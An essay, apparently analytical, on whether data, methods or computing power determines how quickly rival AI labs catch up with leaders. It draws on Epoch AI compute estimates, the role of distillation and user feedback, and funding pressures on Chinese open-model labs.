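In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel takes the short lag between leading labs and their rivals as evidence that data drives AI progress. He argues that rivals can easily distil data through a model's public interface, but can't obtain the training tricks and design details behind the model. If those details mattered most, catching up would be harder than it is.

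Labs can copy methods too. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with far less computing power. Methods spread when researchers change jobs and when labs publish them. A short lag therefore shows that followers can copy whatever matters, which could be data or methods. Even if it is data, most of it could be filtered or machine-written text rather than experts' work.

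Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used in training suggest that catching up takes much less of it than leading does:

| Model | Release | Estimated operations in training | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148.2 |

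The scores are too close to rank the models reliably, and Epoch AI calls its computing estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Even so, xAI apparently used over seven times as much computing as OpenAI without getting a better model, and Moonshot matched both about half a year later using a small fraction of the computing either had used. Moonshot could draw on newer methods and better data, and Anthropic accused it of distillation the following month. The computing estimates exclude experiments and the computing used to build any model Moonshot learned from.

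Epoch AI's April essay nevertheless concludes that computing power matters most in deciding who can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab get several times more out of its computing power. A lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power would still be at a 2.5-to-one disadvantage if distillation were worth a factor of four. The essay also suggests that the lag has stayed steady because the difference in computing power has. Lambert, however, is surprised that closed labs haven't pulled further ahead, given how much more they spend on computing. He thinks distillation helps Chinese labs but isn't decisive, and that new rules against it wouldn't determine who is ahead.

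Because rivals can soon copy the benefits of expert data, most purchases give a lab only a temporary lead. If a lab spends $1 billion a year on experts and its rivals can copy the benefits after four months, only about the last $330 million of its spending sets it apart at any time. The lab has to keep buying to stay ahead, but this can still be worthwhile because customers with difficult work will often pay for the best model available.

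User feedback is more likely to be a lasting barrier. A rival can ask Claude how to fix a program, but it can't see which of Claude's fixes programmers kept. A better product also attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further. Private business records are similarly hard to copy. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that labs with the best models will use them to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if every lab's share of computing power stayed the same.

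Followers also need money to keep up. In mid-2026, Lambert expected that Chinese labs releasing open models could have trouble raising funds as early as late that year, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro's December score doesn't contradict this, since any effect would not appear until 2027.
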